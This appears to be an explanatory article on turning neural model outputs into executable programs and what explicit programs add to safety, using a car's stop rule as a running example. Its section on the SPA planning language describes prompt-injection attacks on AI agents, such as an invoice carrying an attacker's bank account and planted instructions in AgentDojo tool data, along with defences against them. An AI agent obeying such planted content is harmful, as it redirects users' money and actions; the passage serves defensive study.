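# Turning neural model outputs into executable programs, and what the explicit program adds to safety

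## How a neural network's output becomes a program

In an AI system built with neuro-symbolic programming, a neural network turns raw input, such as a photograph, a screen or a passage of text, into labels, objects or numbers, and an explicit program works out the answer or action from those values. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time. In many systems since 2022, a large language model also writes the program. Researchers have used the approach to answer questions about images, control robots and operate websites and desktop software. Developers of self-driving cars disagree about how much of the approach driving requires.

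The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single network that maps input directly to an answer or action, such as camera pixels to steering commands. Supporters of explicit programs claim three safety advantages over it: engineers can state rules that must always hold, confine a later change to one part of the system, and read afterwards what the system did. How far each claim holds depends on where the program comes from and what its names refer to.

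### One question, line by line

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, a system that answers questions about images and edits them on instruction. VisProg gives the language model GPT-3 a few example questions with programs that the researchers wrote by hand, then a new question. GPT-3 generates a program for the new question following the same pattern, without receiving the image.

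One of the hand-written programs answers the question "Does the traffic cone have white color?" The prompt contains no picture, so the stored values below are for an imagined photograph of a street with one orange cone.

| Program line | What runs | Value stored |
|---|---|---|
| `BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='traffic cone')` | A neural object detector | One rectangle around the cone |
| `IMAGE0=Crop(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)` | Ordinary image-processing code | A small picture of the cone |
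| `ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What color is the traffic cone?')` | A neural question-answering model | "orange" |
| `ANSWER1=Eval("'yes' if {ANSWER0} == 'white' else 'no'")` | A Python comparison | "no" |
| `RESULT=ANSWER1` | Nothing further | "no" |

The detector and the question-answering model are perception models, which are networks that map raw input to labels, objects or values. A program instruction that calls one, such as `Loc` or `Vqa`, is a neural primitive. The names on the left of each line are symbols, which are named values or true/false statements that the program operates on. The whole program is an intermediate representation, a term that also covers formulas, plans and scene graphs (lists of the objects in an image and their relations).

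The interpreter is the software that runs the lines. VisProg's interpreter starts with a dictionary that contains only the image. At each line it looks up the inputs by name, runs the module and stores the result under a new name. The execution trace is the record of these steps, with their inputs and outputs. VisProg turns it into a web page with a picture of every intermediate result.

Suppose the cone has white bands. The question-answering model may still return "orange", so the comparison fails and the system wrongly answers "no". A reader of the trace can find the fault in the fourth line, which compares a single colour word with "white" although the question was whether the cone has any white on it. The fault is harder to find if the detector draws its rectangle around an orange bollard, because every later line then runs correctly on the wrong object. No line of the program checks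 the grounding of "traffic cone", which is the link between the phrase and actual cones.

Both kinds of fault occur in practice. Gupta and Kembhavi read about 100 traces for each of their tasks. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, wrong programs were the leading cause of error and affected 16% of the samples. On a benchmark of statements about pairs of images, perception was the weak point, and they estimated that a better question-answering model could raise performance by up to 24%. Using a program improved accuracy only slightly. On a subset of GQA, VisProg's question-answering model scored 47.8% alone, while the full system scored 48.2% in a single run with randomly chosen examples and 50.5% with a vote over five runs.

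### A car that must stop

The running example for safety is a car with one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take it from a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images with labels for whether the vehicle may proceed. As a program it is short:

```
pedestrian = detect(image, "pedestrian")
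red_light  = detect(image, "red light")
if pedestrian or red_light:
    stop()
else:
    go()
```

The perception model, however, outputs probabilities rather than true or false. In the example of Marconato and colleagues, these are 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. A designer can convert them to truth values with a threshold. With a cut-off at 0.5, `red_light` becomes true, `pedestrian` becomes false, and the car stops. Alternatively, the designer can add up the probabilities of all combinations that require a stop. The car may go only when both are absent, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the two detections are independent, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

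The two methods agree here, but they can disagree. If the model gives each symbol a probability of 0.4, the threshold makes both symbols false and the car drives on. The sum gives a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 in favour of stopping, so the car stops. The same network and rule can therefore produce opposite actions, so anyone judging such a system has to examine how it converts probabilities to symbols as well as the rule.

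The rule's logical form also matters. Marconato and colleagues write it as an equivalence, (pedestrian ∨ red_light) ⇔ stop, where ∨ means "or". The earlier *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) uses a one-way implication, (pedestrian ∨ red_light) ⇒ stop. The implication forbids driving on when there is a pedestrian or a red light but always allows stopping, so a car that never moves satisfies it. The equivalence also forbids stopping when there is neither, even if a cyclist is in the car's path. A safety rule usually needs only the implication, but the car then needs some other way to determine when to drive.

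Labeling every symbol is expensive, so developers often train the perception model only on whether the final stop-or-go decision was right. The model can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the decisions are right but the symbols have the wrong meanings, for example when `red_light` is also true for pedestrians.

### From learned modules to ordinary Python

Early programs of this kind were less explicit than they looked. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) split question answering between two neural networks. A program generator π turns the question q into a program z = π(q), and an execution engine φ applies the program to the image x to give an answer a = φ(x, z). The researchers fixed only a vocabulary of functions and the number of inputs each function takes. Each function had its own small network of the same general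 design, which learned the function's behaviour in training.

CLEVR is a benchmark of algorithmically generated questions, each with a correct program attached. The system scored 95.4% on it when trained with 18,000 of those programs and 96.9% with all 700,000, compared with 92.6% for people and 73.2% for the best competing model. But its modules passed grids of numbers to one another, so a person could read the program without being able to interpret these intermediate values. The training also didn't force each module to do what its name suggested.

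VisProg instead called networks that other researchers had already trained on well-defined tasks, and the values passed between steps became boxes, words and counts. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) kept the notation of Johnson and colleagues but replaced the program generator with Codex, a language model for code, and the execution engine with the standard Python interpreter. Codex receives a description of the available functions, with their inputs, outputs and purpose, and writes ordinary Python that calls them.

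To work out how many muffins each child in a picture can have in a fair split, the generated code calls `find("muffin")` and `find("kid")`, stores lists of eight and two items, and divides the first length by the second to get 4. The division will be correct even if the detector miscounts the muffins. On GQA the system scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, which it uses to answer simple visual questions, and 72.1% for a specially trained end-to-end model. Surís and colleagues claim that running the code in Python makes the system faithful "by construction", but this claim needs care when someone uses a trace to explain an error.

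*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to robots. A language model turns an instruction such as "move rightwards until you see the apple" into a loop that calls an object detector and sets the robot's velocity until the detector finds an apple. Before the code runs, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no special variables and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, Python functions that run text as code. The system also gives the code a list of the functions it may call. These measures limit what the code can access on the computer, but they don't establish that the robot's movement is safe. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies physical grounding as the central bottleneck for robot code, because code is discrete while movement is continuous, noisy and dependent on calibration and contact.

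Some of the image-reasoning field has since moved away from complete programs. *VTOS* (2026) notes that recent commercial systems build image manipulation directly into the model's reasoning loop. The model crops or enlarges a picture, then uses the result to choose its next step. Such a system can log its tool calls, but it doesn't produce a complete program that an engineer could examine before the run.

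### Fresh, frozen and learned programs

VisProg and ViperGPT write a new program for every question. This is flexible, but it means no person reviews the program before it runs. Any check has to be automatic and fast, or apply to the language in general rather than to the particular program.

A developer can instead write one program for a family of tasks, test it and freeze it. *VisualCoding* (2026) describes this approach for visual problems. The method runs a draft solver on labelled examples, revises it based on the results, and then reuses the final version unchanged. The solver's output becomes the final answer only when it is valid and the input is within scope. Otherwise the system needs a fallback, which is often an unstructured neural agent. The safety of a frozen program then covers only the inputs that the program handles itself.

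*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a web agent that fixes its program, including every operation the program may perform, before a language model reads any website content. The program may still call a language model for a narrow task, such as classifying a review, but that model has no tools and can only return a value. A malicious page can therefore corrupt the classification and whatever the program does with it, but it cannot add an operation.

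In the remaining arrangement, the system learns the program itself, which may be a controller. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) converts an agent's recorded actions at a computer into a reusable script that combines keyboard shortcuts and file operations with neural primitives such as "click on the item that fits this description". A judge model reviews the runs, and another agent repairs the script. In one example, the repaired script successfully made every slide of a presentation blue in all three runs, but three runs are too few to establish reliability.

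The learned program may also be a model of the environment that an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent explores unfamiliar turn-based games and keeps its current hypothesis about how they work as a Python codebase, which it rewrites as evidence comes in. LLM+P, an older method that *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses as a comparison, relies on a supplied model that lists each action's effects and its preconditions, the conditions that must hold before the action may run. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code of this kind as exactly reproducible, since a language model writes it but does not run it. A mistaken model will therefore give the same wrong prediction every time.

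### What the program is supposed to add to safety

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the program can reach. For the car, one invariant could be that `go()` never runs while `pedestrian` or `red_light` is true. The interpreter can test this before each action because the rule and the program use the same names.

An end-to-end driving model contains no such names. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) considers the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. To state this rule in terms of the network's input, an engineer would have to describe in pixels every position, shape and angle in which a stop sign can appear. The paper points out that anyone who could do that would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

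Engineers can also impose a rule on an end-to-end model, but less directly. They can add a penalty during training for outputs that break the rule. Marconato and colleagues discuss one such penalty, the semantic loss, and warn that the rule is then not used at run time. The outputs are guaranteed to obey it only if training reduces the penalty to exactly zero, and even then the model may break the rule on new inputs. Xie and colleagues propose a second network that detects stop signs, so that the rule becomes "if the detector fires, the driving network must brake". This reintroduces an explicit symbol for the stop sign, so the rule's reliability depends on the detector's accuracy.

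The claim about updates depends on the program being divided into parts. *CASSANDRA* (2026), a method for learning models of uncertain environments, keeps separate functions for the effects of actions, for changes that happen on their own and for preconditions, so a language model can revise a faulty function without rewriting the others. Retraining an end-to-end model adjusts weights that may affect many of its decisions. Parts of a program can still depend on each other, however. If an engineer replaces the car's pedestrian detector, the text of the stop rule stays the same, but the situations that trigger it change.

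There is some early evidence that traces help users correct errors. When users of VisProg read the traces of failed image edits and reworded their instructions, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. Gupta and Kembhavi give no figure for users who reworded without a trace, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. A trace of the stop rule can record that the car stopped because `red_light` was true, but it cannot establish that there was a red light.

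Waymo, the robotaxi company, trains much of its system end to end but keeps explicit objects, attributes and road maps alongside the network's internal values. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), this lets a separate layer in the car validate what the driving model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so it is not simply a list of rules that an outsider could read. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes or how many crashes it has prevented.

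Tesla instead moved away from its modular system. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that system was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The stop rule is simple enough to avoid that difficulty. It is much harder to write rules for how long to wait for someone who hesitates at the kerb, or how much room to leave a cyclist when a van is close behind.

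## Choosing the program language and writing the program

The stop rule could be Python code, a plan in a small purpose-built language, or a logical formula. The choice determines what the program can do and what a software checker can establish about it without running it. In general, the more a language can express, the less a checker can decide about programs written in it.

### Full and restricted Python

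ViperGPT's programs are ordinary Python, which can express any computation. No algorithm can decide for every Python program whether it will finish, or whether it will ever call a particular function. A checker can confirm that the text is valid Python and search it for suspicious patterns, but it must either let some harmful programs through or reject some harmless ones.

A common compromise is to remove the most dangerous features. *Code as Policies* rejects imports and calls that run text as code, and CaMeL, a defence for AI agents that handle untrusted text, uses a restricted subset of Python. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, argue that such a subset still has three features that make checking difficult. Dynamic types let a variable hold a number at one moment and text the next. Exceptions, errors that interrupt a program, can divert it from almost any line. Reflection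 lets code inspect and change parts of the program while it runs.

The stop rule shows why the first two matter. Suppose the camera delivers no picture and `detect` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Python treats `None` as false in an `if` statement, so if both detections fail this way, the program calls `go()`. If `detect` raises an exception instead, the program calls neither `stop()` nor `go()` unless other code catches the error. Neither outcome is visible in the text of the rule.

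Tallam and Miller propose replacing Python with a language that has bounded loops, simple conditions, no reflection, and security labels built into its types. They don't implement the language or measure how often Python's features cause failures in practice.

### A small planning language

Girrens and Wang (2026) built a small language for *SPA*, a system for AI agents that read email, search the web and use other software tools for a person. For each request, a language model writes a complete plan in this domain-specific language, which can express only what one kind of task needs. A checker examines the plan, and an interpreter then runs it without adding, removing or reordering steps.

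Girrens and Wang set four requirements for the language:

- Verifiability: a checker must be able to examine the plan's structure and follow information through it. The language therefore has no arithmetic and no functions that the model defines itself.
- Reliable generation: the language has few kinds of step, with a uniform layout, so that a language model can write valid plans consistently.
- Expressiveness: plans must still cover common work, such as reading, extracting, branching, repeating and reporting.
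- Reuse: steps that produce new values must carry a description of them, so that a later request can find and use the result.

A plan can use six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, having an isolated language model interpret text, displaying output, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. The isolated model has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format.

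SPA's language is for digital tools rather than cars, but it can also express the stop rule, which takes six lines in Python. `STOP` and `GO` below abbreviate two more tool steps with the same fields as the first two.

```
{"steps": [
  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "detect",
   "inputs": {"object": "pedestrian"}, "output": "pedestrian",
   "intent": "look for people",
   "output_semantics": "true if a person is in view"},
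  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "detect",
   "inputs": {"object": "red light"}, "output": "red_light",
   "intent": "look for a red signal",
   "output_semantics": "true if a red light is in view"},
  {"type": "condition",
   "predicate": {"op": "eq", "left": {"var": "pedestrian"}, "right": true},
   "true_branch": [STOP],
   "false_branch": [
     {"type": "condition",
      "predicate": {"op": "eq", "left": {"var": "red_light"}, "right": true},
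      "true_branch": [STOP],
      "false_branch": [GO]}]}
]}
```

Each condition in SPA allows only one comparison, with no `and` or `or`. To stop for a pedestrian or a red light, the plan therefore needs a second condition inside the first one's false branch, and the stop step appears twice. This makes the plan longer, and someone who edits it later could change one copy and forget the other. But the restriction also lets a checker list every route through the plan. The three routes here are `STOP` if there is a pedestrian, `STOP` if there is a red light but no pedestrian, and `GO` if there is neither.

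A failed detection also has a defined result. The interpreter checks each value against its declared format and ends the run if they don't match, so an empty value can't count as "false". For an email assistant, ending the run is usually safe because nothing further happens. A car that receives no instruction keeps moving, so its designer would also have to specify a default action.

SPA's checker uses provenance, the recorded origin of a value, to decide where that value may go. The people who deploy the system set two kinds of label, one for how secret data is and one for how far it can be trusted. When a step combines several values, the result takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them. With levels that run from low to high, a tool call passes only if both of these conditions hold:

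- secrecy of the input ≤ the highest secrecy the tool may receive
- trust in the input ≥ the lowest trust the tool accepts

A step inside a branch also inherits the labels of the branch's condition, because that condition determined whether the step would run.

Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Monday the user asks the agent to save the invoice details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in the text, since a sensible plan would send the money to the wrong account. SPA stores the account number with its low-trust label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects Tuesday's plan before any tool runs.

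This protection also blocks some legitimate tasks, because legitimate invoices come from outside too. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and no label checks, the agent completed 53.0% of the tasks and attacks succeeded in 0.4% of 949 runs. With label checks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The checker typically rejected plans because they passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input.

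On this benchmark, the labels prevented the four attacks that still succeeded without them, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The study didn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks the fixed plan had already prevented. The fourth requirement, reuse, worked well. In a version of the benchmark with several connected requests and no label checks, later plans retrieved the stored result they needed in 95.4% of the cases where it existed. The planning model received only the result's description.

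The labels also depend on the deployer's judgment. If `go` requires trusted input and the deployer marks the camera's readings as untrusted, because anyone can hold up a picture of a red light, the checker will always reject the stop plan. If the deployer marks the readings as trusted, the plan passes whether or not the detector is accurate.

### Logical formulas

A logical formula expresses less again. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, use programs that take an image and return true or false. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, lists the objects, properties and actions in the image. The program then combines these symbols with "and", "or", "not", counts and comparisons. In this notation, the condition for stopping is:

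```
or(exists_object(get_objects(IMG), pedestrian),
   exists_object(get_objects(IMG), red light))
```

Every part has a type, and the grammar combines only parts with matching types, so every program it produces is valid. The language is small enough for an ordinary search algorithm to write the program. In several tests, the algorithm receives six images that show a concept and six that don't. It has ten seconds to find the formula that classifies the most images correctly, and it breaks ties by choosing the formula that is more probable under the grammar.

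For one set of birthday pictures, a vision-language model alone proposed the rule "contains candle or candles", which also matched a picture in the other group. The intended rule required both candles and a birthday cake. Using formulas with InternVL3-8B, a small vision-language model, raised average accuracy over five datasets from 57.4% to 70.9%. Guessing would score 50%. More than one rule can still fit twelve pictures. If children appear in all six birthday pictures and in none of the others, "contains a child" will score as well as the intended rule.

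The main strength of formulas is in checking. If every symbol is either true or false, a checker can try every combination, which means four for the two symbols in the stop rule and 2ⁿ for n symbols. It can therefore prove that the formula never permits driving while `red_light` is true. But a formula of this kind can't describe a sequence of actions, such as slowing down, waiting and then turning.

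| Language | What it can express | What a checker can decide before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full Python | Any computation | Whether the syntax is valid; no general answer on whether the program finishes or which functions it calls |
| Restricted Python | Most computations, with approved functions | Whether forbidden features are absent; types and errors remain hard to predict |
| SPA's plan language | Tool calls, branches and loops over lists | Which tools the plan may call, in what order, and where each input comes from |
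| Logical formula | True-or-false conditions over named symbols | Whether the formula obeys a rule for every combination of symbol values |

A designer can also combine languages, for example by writing the stop rule as a formula and the route planning in Python. The checker's result then covers only the formula, and it protects the car only if every movement command from the Python code must pass through the formula.

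### Writing the program once

SPA writes a new plan for each request. Repetitive work, such as processing invoices, is better suited to a program that a language model writes once. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for business workflows, particularly in healthcare.

The developer first describes the workflow in a specification file. The system selects a tested template that already contains routine parts, such as database connections and error handling. A language model fills in the business logic, in narrow functions of 20 to 50 lines. The finished code then goes through four checks:

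1. A security scan looks for known kinds of vulnerability.
2. Standard tools check the syntax and types.
3. The system runs the code on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. The system compares the outputs with known correct answers.

If a check fails, the model is given the errors in its prompt and rewrites the code. Once the code passes all four checks, it runs without further changes. Some steps still need a neural model, for example to extract a diagnosis from a doctor's notes. The program can call a language model for such a step, but the prompt, the answer format and the conditions for making the call stay fixed.

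One example program decides whether an insurer should cover a GLP-1 drug, a medicine for diabetes and weight loss. A language model reads the patient's chart and returns four values: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, their A1C (a measure of blood sugar), their body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. Ordinary code then approves patients who have diabetes, or who have a BMI of at least 30 and whose earlier treatments failed, and denies all others. Someone reviewing a denial can find the line of code that produced it.

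The same example shows why a person should compare generated code with its specification. The specification requires a check that BMI is between 10 and 100. The printed program instead sends a case to a person if A1C is outside 3 to 20, although the coverage rule never uses A1C. The BMI check may be in the extraction step, whose code the paper doesn't print. The A1C check also misses a reading of 0, because Python treats 0 as false.

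Trooskens and colleagues first tested the system on 400 tasks that require choosing the right function and inputs for a written request. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, compared with 552 for each direct call to the model. A program therefore uses fewer tokens in total than direct calls after about 17 runs (9,600 ÷ 552 ≈ 17.4). The median response time fell from 2,004 milliseconds to 4.5.

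The system produced an accepted program for 384 of the 400 tasks. The programs for the other 16 passed the syntax check and ran without errors but returned wrong values, which only the comparison with known answers revealed. The paper reports 100% reliability for the accepted programs. Since these had already matched the known answers, that figure is better evidence of repeatability than of correctness on new inputs.

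Extracting data from invoices required model calls at run time. On 5,680 invoices, a program that used only fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A program with confined model calls extracted 80.0% correctly, the same as a direct call to the model for each invoice, and did better on individual line items (80.4% compared with 74.5%). Its median time was also shorter (2.7 seconds compared with 6.3), but its mean time was 10.3 seconds because about one run in ten needed retries and the slowest took about three minutes.

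Two other results weaken the safety case. The code scan missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, although it raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. The generated code also scored 23.8 on a standard measure of the number of separate paths through a function, compared with 8 for code written by people, and the extra branches make it harder to audit. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, so these figures are largely developers' measurements of their own system.

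*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes a related design that keeps the data itself away from the language model. In its example, a user asks which bird species caused the most expensive collisions with aircraft. The model receives a 4 KB description of a 1.2 MB table and writes a short program, which runs on the user's computer. The same program can process next year's table, but a reused program can become wrong when its input changes.

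Before each reuse, the software checks that the two columns the program needs are still there. This catches a renamed column, but Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't catch a column whose costs are now recorded in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The program would still run without errors, but its totals would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Learning a program and when to trust it

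*VisualCoding* also reuses programs but adds a rule, learned from examples, for deciding when to trust each program's answer. It works on task families, such as jigsaw puzzles or mazes, for which a developer has questions with known answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, writes a first program for a family. The program can use ordinary Python and a fixed library of 30 entries for jobs such as measuring colours, finding shapes, detecting objects and querying a neural model. The system runs the program on every training example without giving it the answers, then sends Gemini a record of which answers were right, any errors, and the intermediate images and measurements. Gemini revises the program, and the system compares each new version with the best one so far to find which examples it newly solves and which it no longer solves.

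The system next fits a scope rule, which determines when to accept the program's answer. The rule uses diagnostics, which are measurements the program reports with its answer. For instance, a program that looks for a repeating pattern can report how strong the repetition was, and the rule could accept the answer only if that strength exceeds a threshold. By default, a rule can combine at most two such comparisons for each route the program declares.

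For training example i, let sᵢ = 1 if the rule accepts the program's answer and cᵢ = 1 if that answer is correct. The system searches for the rule that

maximises Σ sᵢ, subject to (Σ sᵢcᵢ) / (Σ sᵢ) ≥ τ and Σ sᵢ ≥ n.

The rule should accept as many answers as possible, provided that it accepts at least n answers and at least a share τ of them are correct. The strict version sets τ at 0.95 and n at 3. A looser version sets τ at 0.50 and n at 5, but also requires evidence that the program beats the base agent, the neural agent that would otherwise answer the question.

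The system then leaves out one training example at a time, refits the rule on the rest and tests it on the omitted example. Under the strict version, at least 90% of the answers accepted in this test must be correct, and at least 80% of the refits must produce the same rule. The rule must also accept at least half of the training examples. If a program meets these conditions, the system freezes both the program and the rule.

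If the frozen program's answer to a new question is invalid or out of scope, the base agent answers instead, without receiving the program's output. For families without an acceptable program, the agent receives any available written advice drawn from earlier attempts.

These conditions are weaker than they may look. The training set averages about 21 examples per family, but only about 9 on one of the four benchmarks, where a rule could be based on five accepted answers. A program that is right 55% of the time would get all five right about once in twenty attempts, and the system tries many programs and rules. The leave-one-out test refits the rule but not the program, which Gemini wrote after seeing all the examples. According to the paper, its selection tests don't guarantee better results on new questions.

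Average accuracy on new questions nevertheless rose from 66.8% to 76.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the base agent. The best competing method, XSkill, reached 71.7%. The evaluation covered 69 task families and 2,960 test questions from four benchmarks of visual puzzles and reasoning.

The system used programs for only 27 of the 69 families, so they don't account for the whole improvement. The paper separates the effects of programs and written advice on one benchmark, TIR-Bench. The agent alone averaged 60.5% over four attempts per question, programs without written advice raised this to 74.3%, and the full system reached 76.3%. Accuracy on jigsaw puzzles rose from 4.4% to 95.0%, which accounts for about 9.7 points of the full system's 15.8-point gain.

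TIR-Bench also tests the scope rules. The agent answered 341 questions correctly in all four attempts, and programs without written advice preserved all of those successes. On the 194 questions that the agent never answered correctly, programs took over 88 times and were right 81 times, so the scope rules accepted seven wrong answers.

The programs also helped weaker models. Average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 68.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 60.7% to 71.7% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and from 34.7% to 63.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. These tests reused answers that the programs had already computed, and the weaker model handled the remaining questions. The gains show how much work a weaker model can leave to the programs, but not how the programs would perform if a weaker model also supplied their perception.

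Whether a program is worth using depends partly on the fallback model. Flash-Lite scored 61.9% with programs used only for the families where programs had helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing the families by Flash-Lite's own training results raised the score to 68.6%, with programs serving 40 families.

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and having Gemini rewrite the programs for five task families on TIR-Bench. Accuracy on the whole benchmark was 75.9% with full feedback, 73.5% when Gemini wrote each candidate without feedback on the earlier ones, and 68.3% when the system didn't fit scope rules while developing the programs. Fitting scope rules therefore made more difference than feedback, as it also did on a second benchmark, MIRA.

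A further comparison kept the programs the same and changed how the agent used them on TIR-Bench:

| How the agent used the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As written instructions | 69.4% |
| As code it could choose to call | 73.2% |
| As a computed result, with the model giving the final answer | 75.5% |
| Not at all: the system returned the program's answer directly | 76.3% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from 268 questions. When the model gave the final answer, it turned ten correct results into wrong answers and corrected four wrong ones. Direct execution was more accurate overall, but it removed a check that would have caught those four errors.

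### Testing a program before trusting it

VisualCoding can test its programs on labelled examples because the task family is known in advance. A system that writes a new program for each question usually has no correct answer to compare with. It can still use a property test, which checks that an answer has the right general form.

In *PropTest*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this early on with ViperGPT's tools and the language models of the time. A language model writes the tests first, then a program with those tests in its prompt. For the question "What kind of cuisine is this?", the tests check that the answer is text, has one or two words, and names a type of cuisine, as judged by a language model. If the program crashes or its answer fails a test, a fallback model answers the question.

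With the small model Llama3-8B, Koo and colleagues raised accuracy on GQA from ViperGPT's 40.1% to 46.1%. Most of the gain came from writing the tests before the program. Accuracy was already 45.8% when they kept the tests in the prompt but didn't run them on the answers. Crashes and syntax errors also fell, from 411 to 263 in total.

The tests were a much weaker safeguard. About 90% of the programs ran without an error or a failed test, yet the whole system answered only 46.1% of the questions correctly. Even if all the correct answers came from programs that passed, nearly half of the answers that passed were wrong. Some of these may have been synonyms of the right answer, marked wrong because the benchmark requires an exact match. Koo and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to loose tests. For a yes-or-no question, for example, a test may check only that the answer is "yes" or "no".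 The tests also rejected some correct answers, including about 8% of the benchmark's own.

A unit test is stricter. It runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct answer for that input. One input is rarely enough, because a program can be right by accident. VisProg's traffic cone program, which compares a single colour word with "white", is an example. Three test pictures would expose its fault:

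| Test picture | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain orange cone | no | no |
| Plain white cone | yes | yes |
| Orange cone with white bands | yes | no, if the neural model replies "orange" |

The program gives the right answer for the first two pictures although its logic is wrong. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark that contained only plain cones. Accuracy on final answers therefore overstates how many programs are correct. The overstatement is larger when wrong logic has a good chance of producing the right answer, as with yes-or-no questions.

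Developers can also test the logic without pictures by replacing each neural primitive with a stand-in, called a stub, that returns a chosen value. If the stub for the cone question returns "orange and white", the comparison with "white" fails and the program outputs "no", which reveals the same fault. The fault must be in the program, because no perception model ran.

For the Python stop rule, each symbol can be true, false or `None`, which gives nine combinations. The program calls `go()` in four of them. In one, both symbols are false and driving is permitted, but in the other three at least one reading is missing and the program treats it as false. Testing all nine combinations takes almost no time, so a system could run the tests on a program that a language model has just written, provided someone has already specified the correct action for each combination.

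## Checking that the program's symbols match the world

Stub tests can show that the stop rule acts correctly when `pedestrian` is true, but they don't check whether `pedestrian` is true when someone is in the road. The perception model can make ordinary mistakes, such as missing a person in heavy rain, which lower the share of correct decisions in a test. It can also learn a reasoning shortcut, in which case every decision is correct even though the symbols have the wrong meanings.

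### Counting the possible meanings

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut by comparing the true values of the symbols with the values that the perception model reports. Let g be the true values for an image, so that g = (1, 0) means a pedestrian and no red light. Let α(g) be the values that the model reports for images of that kind, and let β be the rule that turns values into an action. The remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

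- α(g) differs from g for at least one combination.
- The network is able to learn α.
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The last condition means that the reported values always lead to the right action. For the stop rule, with all four combinations in the data, these are the reports that satisfy it:

| True values (pedestrian, red light) | Right action | Reported values that produce it |
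|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) |

A remapping picks one entry from each row, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings keep every action correct. One gives the true values, and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two names, and another labels every hazard as a red light. A network can also mix shortcuts, for example by giving two of them a probability of one half each, so there are infinitely many shortcuts in total.

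*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a general formula for the number of remappings that keep every action right when the data contain every combination of symbols. If n_y combinations lead to action y, the number is the product of n_y^n_y over all actions. Under the stop rule, three combinations lead to "stop" and one does not, so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 such remappings. If the car must also stop for cyclists, seven combinations lead to "stop" and the number rises to 7⁷ = 823,543. The intended remapping is the only one if each action follows from a single combination, which is true of few useful rules.

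Gaps in the data make the problem worse. If the training images never show a pedestrian without a red light, the report for that combination can take any of four values, so the count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

Now suppose annotators label every training image for pedestrians, and training forces `pedestrian` to match the labels. An image with only a red light must then produce (0, 1), because `pedestrian` must be false and the car must stop. When there is a pedestrian, the car stops whatever the value of `red_light`, so the network can report either value of `red_light` for a pedestrian alone and either value for a pedestrian with a red light. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 remappings. In one of them, `red_light` is true whenever there is any reason to stop.

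The remaining freedom exists because the network can use the parts of the image that show pedestrians when it computes `red_light`. Suppose it computes `red_light` only from the part that shows the traffic signal. Images with no hazard then force the symbol to be false when the signal isn't red, and images with only a red light force it to be true when the signal is red. Because pedestrians can't affect the symbol, its values must stay the same when someone is in the road. If the network also computes `pedestrian` only from the parts that show people, the same argument fixes that symbol, and only the intended remapping remains, even without pedestrian labels.

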